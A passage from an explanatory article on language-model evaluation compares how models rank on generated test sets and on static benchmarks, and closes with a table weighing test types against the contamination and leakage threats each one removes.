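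Kabra and colleagues tested four small models on HotpotQA and on the version of SynthWorlds with invented names. Before the models had trained on PhantomWiki, the two sets agreed on the order of five of the six possible pairs, a Kendall's tau of

(5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

The models in the sixth pair were only 0.4 points apart on SynthWorlds, so even that disagreement may be due to chance. After training, the models ranked in the same order on both sets and on MuSiQue.

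The paired questions of Gu and colleagues gave similar results. After a single search, their four models ranked in the same order with real names as with invented ones. When the models received the right articles, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and gpt-oss-120b changed places, with Gemini slightly ahead on real names and slightly behind on invented ones.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, and some of the models differed so much in ability that almost any reasonable test would have ranked them the same way. None of these experiments was designed to measure agreement between generated and static tests. A proper study would need dozens of models, including several of nearly equal ability and some with known contamination.

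Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because static sets don't always rank models in the same order. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder successor to an earlier programming test, with larger tasks and stricter grading. Of the six models with scores on both versions, five kept the same relative order, but SWE-2 fell from third place, with 50.0%, to last, with 23.9%. That gives a tau of 0.6 between two tests from the same company with the same purpose. The scores alone don't show whether the new tasks exposed a weakness in SWE-2 or the model was better prepared for the old ones.

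The ERNIE results are a warning about the opposite case. If a generated test had placed ERNIE last while the 20 public benchmarks placed it first, many people would have blamed the generated test.

### Choosing a test

The table compares the main types of test, none of which removes every threat. They include tests that use recent facts, such as AntiLeakBench, and tests that use articles written by people, such as RepLiQA.

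| Type of test | Threats it removes | Costs and remaining threats | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static public benchmark | None | Leakage and fact overlap increase with age | Comparison with people and with older models, with closed-book scores alongside |
| Private fixed set | Test-item leakage, while it stays private; fact overlap too, if the documents are private | Expensive to make; outsiders can't check it; each use may reveal questions | Final comparison of models on realistic work |
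| New variants of public items | Recall of exact answers | Variants may be harder; needs a clean model or matched difficulty | Checking whether a public score is inflated |
| Questions about recent facts | Test-item leakage, and fact overlap for the new facts | Expires as cutoffs move; models can guess some answers or rely on outdated ones | Testing whether a model accepts new information |
| Invented articles written by people | Test-item leakage and most fact overlap, until publication | Expensive to repeat; plausible answers are easier to guess | Testing how well a model reads natural prose |
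| Generated world with a new private seed | Test-item leakage and fact overlap | Artificial text; developers can train on the generator | Finding out where a model fails along a chain |
| Paired real and renamed worlds | Most fact overlap, in the renamed version | Models may recognise renamed entities; published pairs become static | Measuring how much background knowledge helps |
| Generated world with a hidden grammar | Test-item leakage, fact overlap and most training on the generator | Others can't check the grammar until its release; testing commercial models reveals it | Comparing models whose developers may have practised |
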